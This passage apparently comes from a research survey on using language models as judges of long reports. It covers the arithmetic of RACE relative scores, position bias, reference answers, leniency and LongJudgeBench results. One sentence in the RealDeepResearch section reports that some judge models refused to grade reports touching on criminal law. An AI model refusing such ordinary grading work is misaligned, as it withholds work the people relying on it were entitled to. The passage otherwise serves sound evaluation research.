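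The formula also compresses the upper part of the scale. With the reference at 8, raising a candidate's total from 4 to 5 adds 5.1 points to its relative score, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 2.6. On a ten-point scale, a perfect candidate gets 55.6 and could score higher only if the judge gave the reference less than 8. So even with a reference, strong candidates score close together, though for a different reason than when they are scored in isolation.

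### Why the anchor can move

RACE has the judge score the reference again for every candidate, so the reference's score can change even though its text doesn't. Suppose the stronger candidate makes the reference look shallow, and the judge gives the reference 7.0 instead of 8.0. The candidate's total is still 8.8, but its relative score rises from 52.4 to 55.7.

The ranking can change too. If the judge gives the reference 6.5 when it reads the weaker candidate, that candidate's 7.2 becomes a relative score of 52.6, ahead of the stronger candidate's 52.4. Developers can check for this problem by recording the reference's score in every call. If that score tends to fall as the candidates improve, it depends on which candidate the judge is reading.

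Scoring the reference again can cancel the judge's strictness in a particular call. If the judge lowers every score by a quarter, the stronger candidate gets 6.6 and the reference gets 6.0, and the relative score is still 52.4. If the judge instead takes two points off every score, they get 6.8 and 6.0, and the relative score becomes 53.1. The ratio cancels only proportional strictness, while subtracting one score from the other would cancel only a flat deduction.

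Averaging over tasks has a further effect. RACE computes a relative score for each task and then averages these, as the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* explains. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and the reference scores 9 on the first and 3 on the second. Systems A and B both earn 13 points in total:

| System | First task (reference: 9) | Second task (reference: 3) | Average relative score |
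|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, which becomes 50.0 | 4, which becomes 57.1 | 53.6 |
| B | 7, which becomes 43.8 | 6, which becomes 66.7 | 55.2 |

B trails A by two points on the first task and leads by two on the second, but it wins overall because a point raises the score more when the reference is weak. If RACE added up the totals before dividing, both systems would get 13/(13 + 12), or 52.0. They would also tie if RACE averaged their differences from the reference. A few weak references can therefore determine which of two closely matched systems ranks higher, even if the judge scores every text perfectly.

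### How the order of the two texts matters

RACE's judge reads both texts in one prompt, so their order can affect the score, as it can in pairwise grading. When Du and colleagues swapped the two texts, RACE's pairwise agreement with human ratings fell from 71.33% to 69.56%.

A constant position effect would do little harm to the ranking. If the candidate always comes first and the first position adds 0.4 to its total, the two candidates get 53.5 and 48.7 instead of 52.4 and 47.4, and their order stays the same. But a score of 50 would no longer mean that a candidate is as good as the reference, because such a candidate would now get 51.2. Position effects do more harm when they vary, for example if the judge favours the first text only when the two are close.

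Two studies from November 2026 measured position effects when judges compared machine-written reports with one another. Liu and colleagues shuffled the reports and found that accuracy changed by up to 7 percentage points. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had three judges compare the same pairs in both orders. Over 1,014 comparisons on specific criteria, GPT-5.5 picked a different winner when the order changed in 6.3% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, RACE's original judge, did so in 15.3%. In a smaller trial, Gemini reversed its readability verdict 20 times, each time picking whichever report came first.

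CompareDR runs every comparison in both orders and averages the results, which takes twice as many model calls. Doing the same in RACE would also give two scores for the reference, so a developer could check how much they differ.

### How much the reference adds in RACE

Du and colleagues tested RACE against human ratings on the 50 Chinese tasks. Four agents each wrote a report for every task, and three annotators with relevant expertise scored the reports. The more than 70 annotators all had master's degrees, and each handled at most three tasks. An annotator took about an hour and a half to read and score the four reports on a task.

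The table shows how well several versions of the method matched these ratings. The rank correlation is Spearman's rho between the judge's and the experts' rankings of the four reports, averaged over tasks.

| Version | Pairwise agreement (%) | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 71.33 | 0.59 |
| RACE without any weights | 71.11 | 0.58 |
| RACE with the two texts swapped | 69.56 | 0.55 |
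| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.33 | 0.58 |
| RACE without the reference | 66.56 | 0.51 |
| Plain scoring prompt | 58.89 | 0.44 |
| Experts with one another | 68.44 | |

Removing the reference lowered agreement by 4.8 points. The rubric made a larger difference, since RACE without a reference still beat the plain prompt by 7.7 points. The weights, which account for much of the method's complexity, added only 0.2 points.

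The test is too small to measure the benefit of the reference precisely. Each task has four reports, which make six pairs, or 300 pairs across all tasks. The 4.8-point difference is about 14 of those pairs. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the two versions gave different verdicts. If they differed on 40 pairs, the full version was right on about 27 and the other on 13, which would rarely happen by chance. If they differed on 80, the split was about 47 to 33, which could easily happen by chance. The six pairs from a task also share the same reports and experts, so they aren't independent.

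The percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs only if the total is 900, three times the number that Du and colleagues describe. They may have counted each expert's preference separately, which would not add any new reports or tasks.

The human ratings were also noisy. Du and colleagues measured how consistent the experts' ratings were for each task. This measure is negative when experts differ more about the same report than the reports differ from one another, and it was negative for 13 of the 50 tasks. They left these tasks out of the rank correlations but kept them in the pairwise agreement.

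RACE agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another, which Du and colleagues present as a sign of reliability. As with GPT-4 on chat answers, that doesn't make the judge better than an expert. The choice of judge also affected the result almost as much as the reference did. With OpenAI's o3 in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full method reached 68.11%.

The reference made little visible difference when the judge ranked whole systems. Du and colleagues averaged each agent's scores over the 50 tasks and calculated the linear correlation with the experts' averages. It was 0.995 for full RACE, 0.975 without the reference and 0.989 for the plain prompt. With only four agents, each correlation rests on four points, and even a poor judge can reach a high value if the agents differ widely. The evidence that the reference helps comes from individual reports, where the judge has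 to separate two answers to the same question.

### Comparative grading on long reports

CompareDR and DeepResearch RewardBench both test whether judges do better when they compare long reports than when they score each one alone. In most of these tests, the judge compares candidates with one another rather than with a fixed reference, so the results are evidence about relative judgment in general more than about anchors.

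Wu and colleagues collected one reviewer's preferences on 80 pairs of machine-written reports and used GPT-5.5 as the judge. The judge matched 77.5% of the preferences when it scored each report separately on one set of criteria, and 82.5% when it compared the two reports on another set, a difference of four pairs. The gain may not come from comparing, because the two sets covered different qualities and the comparisons reused findings from the separate readings. Combining the two sets raised the match to 86.25%. When the judge read both full reports and simply chose the better one, it matched 83.75%, with far less effort.

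A second experiment in CompareDR kept the judge and the criteria the same. An AI model edited 40 reports to produce 120 revisions, and people confirmed that 40 were better than the original, 40 were worse and 40 were about equal. The edits mostly changed the analysis, how claims were qualified and the presentation, while keeping the facts and topics. The judge had to recognise whether each revision was better, worse or about equal. The table covers the 119 revisions that every method scored.

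| Method | Better (of 40) | Worse (of 40) | Equal (of 39) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores and direct comparisons | 32 | 19 | 26 | 64.7 |
| Separate scores only | 6 | 14 | 29 | 41.2 |
| RACE | 12 | 20 | 17 | 41.2 |

Comparing reports directly helped most with readability, where it got 21 of 25 cases right, while scoring them separately got 6. Separate scoring did slightly better on the quality of evidence, with 9 of 18 cases right compared with 8. This may be because a reader can judge clarity by comparing reports but has to check evidence one claim at a time.

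RACE, using a reference written by Gemini, was no more accurate overall than scoring each text separately. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor, because RACE also used a different judge, GPT-5.5, and its own criteria. But it is consistent with how RACE calculates scores. RACE never shows the judge a revision beside its original. It compares each with the reference and then compares the two relative scores, so errors in scoring the reference enter the calculation twice.

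Small scoring errors are enough to matter. Wu and colleagues treated two RACE scores as equal if they differed by no more than about 0.30 points, the cutoff that worked best on these same revisions. If both texts score 8.0, lowering the reference's total by 0.1 raises the relative score from 50.00 to 50.31, a change slightly larger than the cutoff.

Liu and colleagues report a much larger advantage for comparison. They built 331 groups of two, three or four reports, each with an accepted order of quality. Judges that read the reports together were more accurate than judges that scored each report alone, by 24.8 points for pairs, 26.0 for groups of three and 28.4 for groups of four. On pairs, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 was 81% accurate when comparing the reports and 52.5% when scoring them separately.

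A judge got credit only if it gave the better report a strictly higher score. Every tie counted as an error, so the 52.5% does not show that the judge was guessing. A judge that gives many reports an 80 or an 85 will tie often. Part of the advantage of comparison therefore comes from forcing the judge to choose, and a finer scale might recover some of it without any comparison.

The accepted order is a further weakness, because for the tasks from DeepResearch Bench it came from RACE scores. Liu and colleagues kept only groups of texts of similar length whose scores were within 10 points of each other. These close cases are harder to judge, and RACE was probably least reliable on them. As a check, three annotators with PhD-level training ranked each group. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team dropped groups without a consensus. For the other tasks,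 the order came from expert-designed checklists.

Using RACE scores as labels may also be circular, because RACE itself works by comparison and may favour judges that compare. Liu and colleagues reply that people checked the labels and that the two main labelling models were not among those tested. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best average result, is from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the RACE labels.

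This benchmark counts any disagreement with the label as an error, but the label isn't always the better guide. Liu and colleagues examined 52 errors by hand and found that in 63.5% of them the judge had rewarded qualities that weren't in the labelling rubric. A reader with other priorities might agree with the judge. In other cases the label looks sound. On the question about Anthropic's Streamable HTTP, RACE gave 51.4 to a short report that cited the official specification and 43.8 to one four times as long. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the long report for its diagrams, code and performance figures, but the figures came from a single blog post.

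### What a relative score means

A RACE score of 52.4 means that the judge gave the candidate a total 10% higher than the reference's. It doesn't mean that the candidate met 52.4% of the requirements or has a 52.4% chance of being the better report. The score can be mistaken for a probability because its formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. In that model, a text of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). The strengths are estimated from the results of many comparisons, whereas RACE uses rubric scores for a and b. CompareDR uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that also accounts for ties and for how strongly the judge prefers one report.

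A relative score also doesn't measure how hard a benchmark is. If a harder task lowers the candidate's total from 8.8 to 6.6 and the reference's from 8.0 to 6.0, the score is still 52.4. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, encountered this problem with FINDER, a version of DeepResearch Bench with longer, more demanding prompts. RACE scores on the two benchmarks were largely the same, and Gemini Deep Research's score even rose from 48.88 to 50.95. They warn that comparing RACE scores across benchmarks reveals little, although the scores can rank systems within one benchmark.

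Comparisons over time need similar care. Ayanami0730 reported in *DeepResearch Bench*, the project's GitHub page, that GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the official judge in May 2026 because Google was about to retire the older model. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human ratings at least as well as two other possible replacements, but it may still score the reference and the candidates differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini Deep Research scored 48.88 in the original test and 50.21 in September 2026. Both the agent and the judge had changed between the two tests, so the rise of 1.3 points can't be attributed to either one.

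In September 2026, the LongCat-DeepResearch team still used the reference reports that Gemini had written in April 2025. All four agents they tested scored above 50, as had several systems that *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared. LongCat's own agent came first with 55.25, followed by ChatGPT's with 54.95 and Claude's with 53.43. Its 0.30-point lead over ChatGPT's is about as much as a relative score moves when the judge changes the reference's total by 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Averaging over 100 tasks cancels much of the random error in the reference's scores, but not an error that recurs whenever the judge grades a particular system's reports.

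## Why a reference can make grading more accurate

A reference may contain facts the judge lacks. It may also make the judge less likely to pass weak work, or give different judges a common standard. Researchers have tested each of these explanations, mostly on short answers that are either right or wrong.

### Knowledge the judge lacks

A company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. What is its lease expense for 2023? The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months from April to December is $7,875. A judge that treats the first payment as the expense will reject this answer and accept $3,000.

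*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used this question and 159 others by financial professionals, plus 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, counting it as incorrect if it contained any error. After dropping the 14% of responses without a clear verdict, the team had five of the models judge the rest as correct or incorrect. Each judge worked under three conditions: with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference.

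The table shows each judge's agreement with the human ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa, as reported in the April 2026 revision of the paper. The last three columns cover only the questions the judge itself answered wrongly.

| Judge | All: no reference | All: own answer | All: human reference | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own answer | Wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
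| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. A human-written reference helped every judge, especially on those questions, where GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81. The margin of error is about 0.13 either way because there were few cases.

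A judge's own answer adds little on questions the judge gets wrong, because the answer contains the same mistake. If the judge wrongly puts the lease expense at $3,000, it grades every response against that figure. In pairwise grading, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 without a reference to 0.16 with its own answer on the questions it had answered wrongly, and rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on those it had answered correctly. The rise fits the earlier MT-Bench result, where GPT-4 could solve the arithmetic but followed the candidate's error while judging. A separate answer can keep a judge from following such an error, but it can't supply facts the judge lacks.

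Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right final answer through wrong reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4's reference drops a minus sign, which gives an area of 0 and the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, so a judge that followed this reference would mark the right answer wrong.

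Good references can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own answers as references. The advantage disappeared in pairwise grading, where Qwen's F1 score was 0.85 and GPT-4o's was 0.86.

These results probably overstate the benefit of human references. The human graders saw the same references as the judge and were told to treat them as correct even if they noticed an error. Agreement would therefore rise if the judge and the graders just copied their verdicts from the references. The finance references had been checked several times, so errors in them probably caused few wrong verdicts, but the experiment can't distinguish better judgment from reliance on the same reference.

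The same study contains a useful check on whether the reference's facts matter or just its presence. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave the five judges several kinds of reference:

| Reference | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Human-written, but for a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
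| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A good answer to a different question barely helped the grader, so an example of careful expert writing wasn't enough. Machine-written references that had been checked worked almost as well as human-written ones. For short questions like these, checking the reference matters more than having a person write it.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests the knowledge explanation more directly by giving a judge 500 pairs of answers with either the background knowledge needed to check them, a reference answer, or neither. Balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers, was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the knowledge and 0.919 with the reference. The knowledge alone produced about three-quarters of the gain from the reference. Part of the remaining gain arises because a correct short answer often repeats the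 reference, so the judge only has to notice the match.

### Whether newer judges still need the help

The five judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024. Newer models can answer more questions themselves, so on many subjects a reference should help them less. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports this pattern for structured physics problems. On one set of student answers, the models' average fractional error in marking was about 0.04 to 0.12, both with and without a correct solution. The error rose to between 0.29 and 0.60 with a deliberately false solution, so the models did use the solutions they were given, but a correct one helped little because they could already do the physics.

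Small judges still benefit a great deal from a reference. In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* used JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with one correct answer in each, to test 14 small models designed to make quick decisions. With a reference, eleven reached 90.3% to 93.4% accuracy, statistically indistinguishable from Anthropic's much larger Opus. One small model, Kev-4B, reached 91% and 93% on two of JudgeBench's four parts but only 79% on code, where Opus reached 98%. A single reference may be less useful for code because correct programs can look quite different from one another.

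### Leniency

A judge that sees one answer alone tends to rate it generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* says this happens because most answers look strong in isolation. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a test in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then checked one another's feedback. Most of the models approved almost all of the feedback, whether it was right or wrong.

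*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested whether a reference corrects this. The study, which covered three languages, first measured each judge's knowledge of the task it was grading, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges accepted too many wrong answers. Adding one changed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts, though the typical change was smaller. Human verdicts on a subset of the answers generally supported the changes.

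Leniency in a judge model is hard to separate from lack of knowledge. A judge without the correct figure for a lease expense has no basis for rejecting a fluent but wrong explanation of why it is $3,000, so it passes the answer. If missing knowledge is the main cause of leniency, a reference lowers scores by supplying the facts the judge needs to detect errors.

A judge that gives lower scores isn't necessarily more accurate. When Krumdick and colleagues gave their judges false references, the judges passed few wrong responses but rejected many correct ones. Human-written references made both kinds of error less common. Developers who see scores fall after adding a reference should check which answers lost marks.

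Judges with a reference can become too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that compared 624 answers with references wrongly passed 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that came with official answers. The judge passed about 3% of the answers people had marked wrong and rejected 15% of those people had marked correct. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the official one.

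Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the human graders' instructions. Graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) were told to reject "December" when the reference has "December 20". A judge that rejects vague answers would agree with those graders but seem too harsh compared with the graders in *Beyond Case Law*.

Older models show the same tendency more mildly. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had three models grade short answers against references and took the majority verdict. Across three answering models and three question sets, the judges never accepted a larger share of answers than people did. The widest gap was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where people accepted 55% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers and the judges accepted 48%. The judges always had a reference, so the study can't show how lenient they would have been without one.

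### Agreement between judges

Two judges with different ideas of a good answer may disagree less if both see the same example. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports how often its eleven judges picked the same output from a pair. Average agreement between two judges rose from 76.6% without a reference to 81.4% with RefEval and references written by GPT-4o. The rise was largest on HREF, a set of instruction-following tasks (74.2% to 81.8%), and smallest on LLMBar-Adversarial (75.6% to 77.6%).

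In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) caution against relying on percentages like these, which aren't corrected for chance. If each judge picks each of the two outputs half the time, the correction turns 76.6% and 81.4% into kappas of about 0.53 and 0.63.

The judges' gain in accuracy, from 73.7% to 79.1%, is enough to explain the rise in their agreement. If two judges make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so at 73.7% accuracy they agree on 0.737² + 0.263², or 61%, of pairs. At 79.1% they agree on 67%. Real judges agree more often than this because they share some errors, but by this calculation, accuracy alone would raise agreement by about 6 points, and the observed rise was 4.8.

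On LLMBar-Adversarial, accuracy rose by 7 points with a reference, while agreement among judges rose by only 2. Without a reference, many judges had probably chosen the same attractive but worse outputs. The reference would then have reduced some of that agreement while increasing agreement on the right choice in other cases.

Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. If five judges all follow the MT-Bench reference for the triangle, they will agree that its area is 0. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which compares 42 judges with human ratings in eight Indian languages, also argues that agreement among models is not the same as agreement with people.

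A shared reference doesn't remove all the differences between judges. In Badshah and Sajjad's test, three model judges and three human graders had the same references. All three judges gave the same verdict on 72% to 75% of the TruthfulQA answers, while all three human graders did so on 82% to 86%. *GPBam* (2026), a test of long answers to German public law exams, gives three judges the same reference solution but still takes the median of their scores, because one judge may be consistently harsher than another. To check the scale, the judges also grade the reference solution itself, a solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case.

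### A judge's preference for its own answers

Judges tend to overrate text they wrote themselves. Krumdick and colleagues compared how often a model passed its own wrong responses with how often it passed other models' wrong responses. On average, the judges were more lenient with their own, whatever the reference. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference. A human-written reference reduced it.

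Part of this difference would appear even if the judge had no preference for its own writing. Its own wrong responses all come from questions it answered wrongly, while the other models' wrong responses include many to questions it answered correctly, where it could spot the mistake. It would therefore pass more of its own errors, because it would make the same mistakes when grading. It would also reject fewer of its own correct responses. A human reference would narrow the gap by supplying the missing fact, so the result supports an explanation based on missing knowledge at least as well as the claim that references reduce self-preference. Limiting the comparison to questions the judge had answered wrongly would separate the two explanations.

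The risk is clearer when a judge uses its own answer as the reference. If the judge answers the lease question with $3,000 and later grades its own response of $3,000, the two match and the response passes. Krumdick and colleagues warn that a model's own references can increase self-preference even when people have verified them, but leave closer study of the problem to others.

### What should carry over to long documents

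There is no single correct survey of leak detection, but many of the claims in one are either right or wrong. The judge can still learn from the engineer's survey that plastic deadens the sound of a leak. The knowledge explanation should therefore apply to individual claims in long documents, and it should matter most for specialised or recent facts. The reference can't help with claims it doesn't address, and two documents on the same subject may have little in common, as in the Wikipedia comparison.

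The effect on leniency is harder to predict. A thin survey may look strong until the judge reads an expert's beside it, so scores should fall. But a stricter judge may also mark down sound material that the reference leaves out. Incomplete references caused most of the wrongful rejections in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, and every survey leaves out something that another good one covers.

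Two tests from late 2026 suggest that a reference can work poorly when a task has many acceptable answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges looked for errors in 310 news summaries and flagged more error-free sentences when they were given a human-written reference summary. The increase was not statistically significant under one scoring method (p = 0.133) and barely significant under a stricter one (p = 0.047). The paper concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist on a test of following precise instructions.

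News summaries and instruction-following tasks are still far shorter than a survey article. A reference can also help less with them, because a model grading a summary can check facts against the news article, while a model grading a survey may have only its own knowledge.

The shared-standard explanation depends least on there being a single right answer. Judges could agree that a survey should compare methods as carefully as the engineer does, even if the candidate compares different ones. The short-answer evidence gives this idea little support, since a good reference for a different question barely helped. But a correct answer to a finance question doesn't need much organisation or depth, so an unrelated example could offer the judge little guidance. Developers could repeat that check on long documents by giving the judge an equally good survey on another subject, such as bridge inspection.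 If grading improved almost as much as with the engineer's survey, the reference would be helping mainly by showing what good work looks like. Otherwise, most of the improvement would be coming from the facts about pipes.

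## How much references help on long documents

LongJudgeBench, the broadest test of judges on long text, tests the same judges with and without a reference. A reference raised their average accuracy from 53.1% to 58.4%. About three-quarters of the gain came from one task, in which the judge checks whether a worked solution reaches the right final answer. On research reports, surveys and medical reviews, the average gain was about two points.

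### What the test contains

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench from six datasets, five of them existing ones.

| Dataset | What the judge grades | Average length (tokens) | Form of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports | 18,013 | Pointwise |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports | 10,131 | Pointwise |
| SurGE | 164 computer science surveys | 28,758 | Listwise |
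| MA | 120 medical reviews | 4,764 | Pairwise |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 526 pieces of creative writing | 3,509 | Pairwise |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked solutions | 3,053 | Right or wrong |

People supplied the ratings for every dataset. For SurGE, two PhD students in computer science ranked the four surveys on each topic, once for structure and once for content. For MA, eight annotators with medical backgrounds compared pairs of systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the studies on one clinical question. They judged only the depth of the analysis.

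For RealDeepResearch, the team's own dataset, four systems answered 40 research tasks, each worded in four ways, and two annotators scored every report on logic, presentation and bias. The team put false signs of authority and hidden logical flaws in one of the four wordings to see whether they would make the report worse.

Seven models served as judges. Qwen3-32B ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning and counts as two, which makes eight judges in all. Each judge graded with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both a rubric and a reference. Accuracy means pairwise agreement with the human ratings, except on VerifyBench, where it is the share of solutions the judge correctly marks right or wrong.

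Chen and colleagues describe the references only as "reference answers, expert-written reports, or task-specific evidence", and don't say which dataset had which. For VerifyBench, the reference is the known correct answer. For DeepResearch Bench, the standard references are the reports by Google's agent that Du and colleagues use in RACE. If LongJudgeBench reused those, the references behind its largest gain on research reports were machine-written and came from one of the four agents being graded. Google's agent wrote a quarter of the 200 graded reports.

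### Where the gain comes from

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight judges. These averages are calculated from the individual scores that Chen and colleagues report.

| What the judge grades | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench reports | 54.5 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 |
| RealDeepResearch reports | 40.5 | 47.8 | 40.9 | 46.5 |
| Survey structure | 54.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
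| Survey content | 58.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| Medical reviews | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| Average of the five rows above | 51.9 | 55.5 | 53.8 | 53.7 |
| Worked solutions | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 78.4 |
| Average of all six | 52.4 | 55.3 | 58.4 | 57.8 |

The published average for the plain prompt, 53.1%, includes creative writing. That dataset had no suitable references, so it is missing from the 58.4% average with references. Excluding it from the plain-prompt average too raises the gain from 5.3 to 6.1 points, of which worked solutions account for 4.5.

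The large gain on worked solutions is weak evidence of how much references help in grading documents. The human label records whether a solution matches the reference answer, so a judge with the reference only has to find the final answer and compare the two, while a judge without it has to solve the problem. GPT-5.2 scored highest without the reference, at 70.9%, and gained 11 points with it. GPT-4o-mini rose from 40.2% to 79.8%. *No Free Labels* found the same pattern, with judges gaining most on questions they couldn't answer. Half of the worked solutions are also shorter than about 1,700 tokens.

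On the five other measures, seven of the eight judges gained slightly on average from a reference. Qwen3-Max gained the most, 5.4 points, and Kimi-K2.6 lost 3.1. A rubric helped more, with an average gain of 3.6 points compared with 1.9 for a reference. Which of the two helps more therefore depends on whether worked solutions are included. Chen and colleagues include them and conclude that the reference is the best of the four settings.

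Even the best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached only 67.2% over all six measures.

### Research reports

DeepResearch Bench showed the clearest benefit on long documents. A reference raised average accuracy by 8 points, equivalent to about 24 of the 300 pairs of reports, and seven of the eight judges improved. But some of this gain probably comes from breaking ties rather than better judgment.

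With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini must have given many reports the same score. It ordered only 38% of the pairs correctly, fewer than expected from guessing, but ties count as errors, and its scores had a positive rank correlation with the experts' scores (Spearman's rho of 0.40). A judge that preferred the worse reports would have a negative correlation.

Suppose a judge gives four reports 8, 8, 8 and 6, and the last one is the worst. It ranks three of the six pairs correctly and ties the other three, so its accuracy is 50%. If it instead scores the first three 8.3, 8.2 and 8.1 in a random order, it will get half of the previously tied pairs right on average, and its accuracy will rise to 75% even though it is no better at telling those three reports apart.

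Rank correlation is less affected by ties than accuracy is, and it shows a smaller benefit. For the eight judges on DeepResearch Bench, it averaged 0.47 with the plain prompt and 0.51 with the rubric, the reference or both. By this measure the reference helped as much as the rubric, although accuracy was 8 points higher with the rubric than with the reference. That gap is probably because a judge that scores several criteria gives finer-grained totals and ties less often.

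Adding the reference to the rubric lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 70.3%, and only GPT-4o-mini improved. This conflicts with the test of RACE, in which adding a reference to a rubric gained 4.8 points. Both tests used the same 50 Chinese tasks, the same four agents and the same human ratings, but they used different judges and probably different prompts. RACE has its judge score the reference on every criterion. Chen and colleagues say only that the judge is expected to use the reference as an anchor, and they don't print any of the prompts that include a reference. A reference may help more when the prompt requires the judge to score it, but both tests are small, so the results may also differ by chance.

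On RealDeepResearch, a reference made almost no difference on average, but it changed some judges' results a lot. GPT-5.2 rose from 34.3% to 50.4%, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 33.8% to 21.9%. These figures are again low because of ties. The average correlation with the human ratings was about 0.30 with the plain prompt and 0.29 with the reference. Some judges also refused to grade reports that touched on criminal law, and each refusal counted as an error.

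The reference may have helped so little because of what people rated in this dataset. The annotators looked at whether headings matched their sections, whether the language was clear, and whether the argument relied too heavily on authority, but they did not check the facts in depth. A judge can find most of these faults by reading the candidate closely, and another report on the same subject won't help it find them. A rubric can direct the judge to look for them, and here it added 7 points.

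### Surveys

SurGE should be the most useful of the six datasets for anyone who grades survey articles. Each of its 41 topics has four candidates. The survey written by people averages about 23,400 tokens. AutoSurvey, a system that plans and writes surveys in stages, produces about 47,000, and a system that repeatedly revises its drafts produces about 42,400. The fourth candidate comes from a simple system that retrieves some papers and writes about 2,200 tokens. The judge reads all four in one prompt and ranks them.

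With a reference, accuracy rose by 6.4 points on structure (about 16 of the 246 pairs) and fell by 3.9 points on content (about 10 pairs). This is odd because a survey by experts should help most with content, where grading depends on which topics and papers matter.

The test is hard to interpret because the human survey was one of the four candidates. If it was also the reference, the judge saw it twice and could have ranked it first without assessing it. If the experts also ranked it first, the judge would then have three of the six pairs right, and guessing the order of the other three surveys would bring its expected accuracy to 75%.

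Three judges passed 75% on structure with a reference. Qwen3-Max rose from 70.7% to 82.1%, GLM-5.1 from 69.1% to 81.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 70.7% to 79.7%. But a duplicate of the reference would be just as easy to recognise when ranking for content, where GLM-5.1 fell from 75.2% to 61.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 78.5% to 74.0%. So recognition alone doesn't explain the pattern, unless the experts often preferred a machine-written survey's content. Dropping the human survey from the candidates and recalculating accuracy on the other three would rule out recognition as a factor.

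Two of the judges also distort the averages. On survey content with a reference, GPT-4o-mini got 17.1% of pairs right and GPT-5.2 got 22.8%. Their rank correlations were −0.60 and −0.33, so they tended to reverse the experts' order. They may have favoured the very short survey, or they may have confused a ranking, where 1 is best, with a score, where higher is better. Among the other six judges, the reference raised accuracy on structure from 61.9% to 69.0% and lowered it on content from 67.3% to 65.7%.

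### Medical reviews

On medical reviews, the judges did about as well as a coin toss in every setting. A reference changed the average by 1.3 points, or roughly one of the 90 pairs.

The order of the two reviews influenced many of these verdicts. Chen and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted how often a judge picked the same position both times, and so preferred a different review each time. With the plain prompt, this happened on 21% of pairs for Qwen3-32B without reasoning and on 56% for GPT-5.2. The average over the eight judges was 38%. On these pairs, a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. To reach the overall 51.6%, the judges must have been right on only about 53% of the remaining pairs, where their preference did not depend on the order.

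A reference could in principle help here, since the judges seem to lack specialised knowledge. The reference may have been the dataset's summary of the key insights from each published review. If so, the judges had the experts' conclusions and still couldn't tell which of two reviews had the deeper analysis. Preferences about depth are also subtle, and a few of the pairs may have been close enough for the eight annotators to disagree.

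### Rankings with and without a reference

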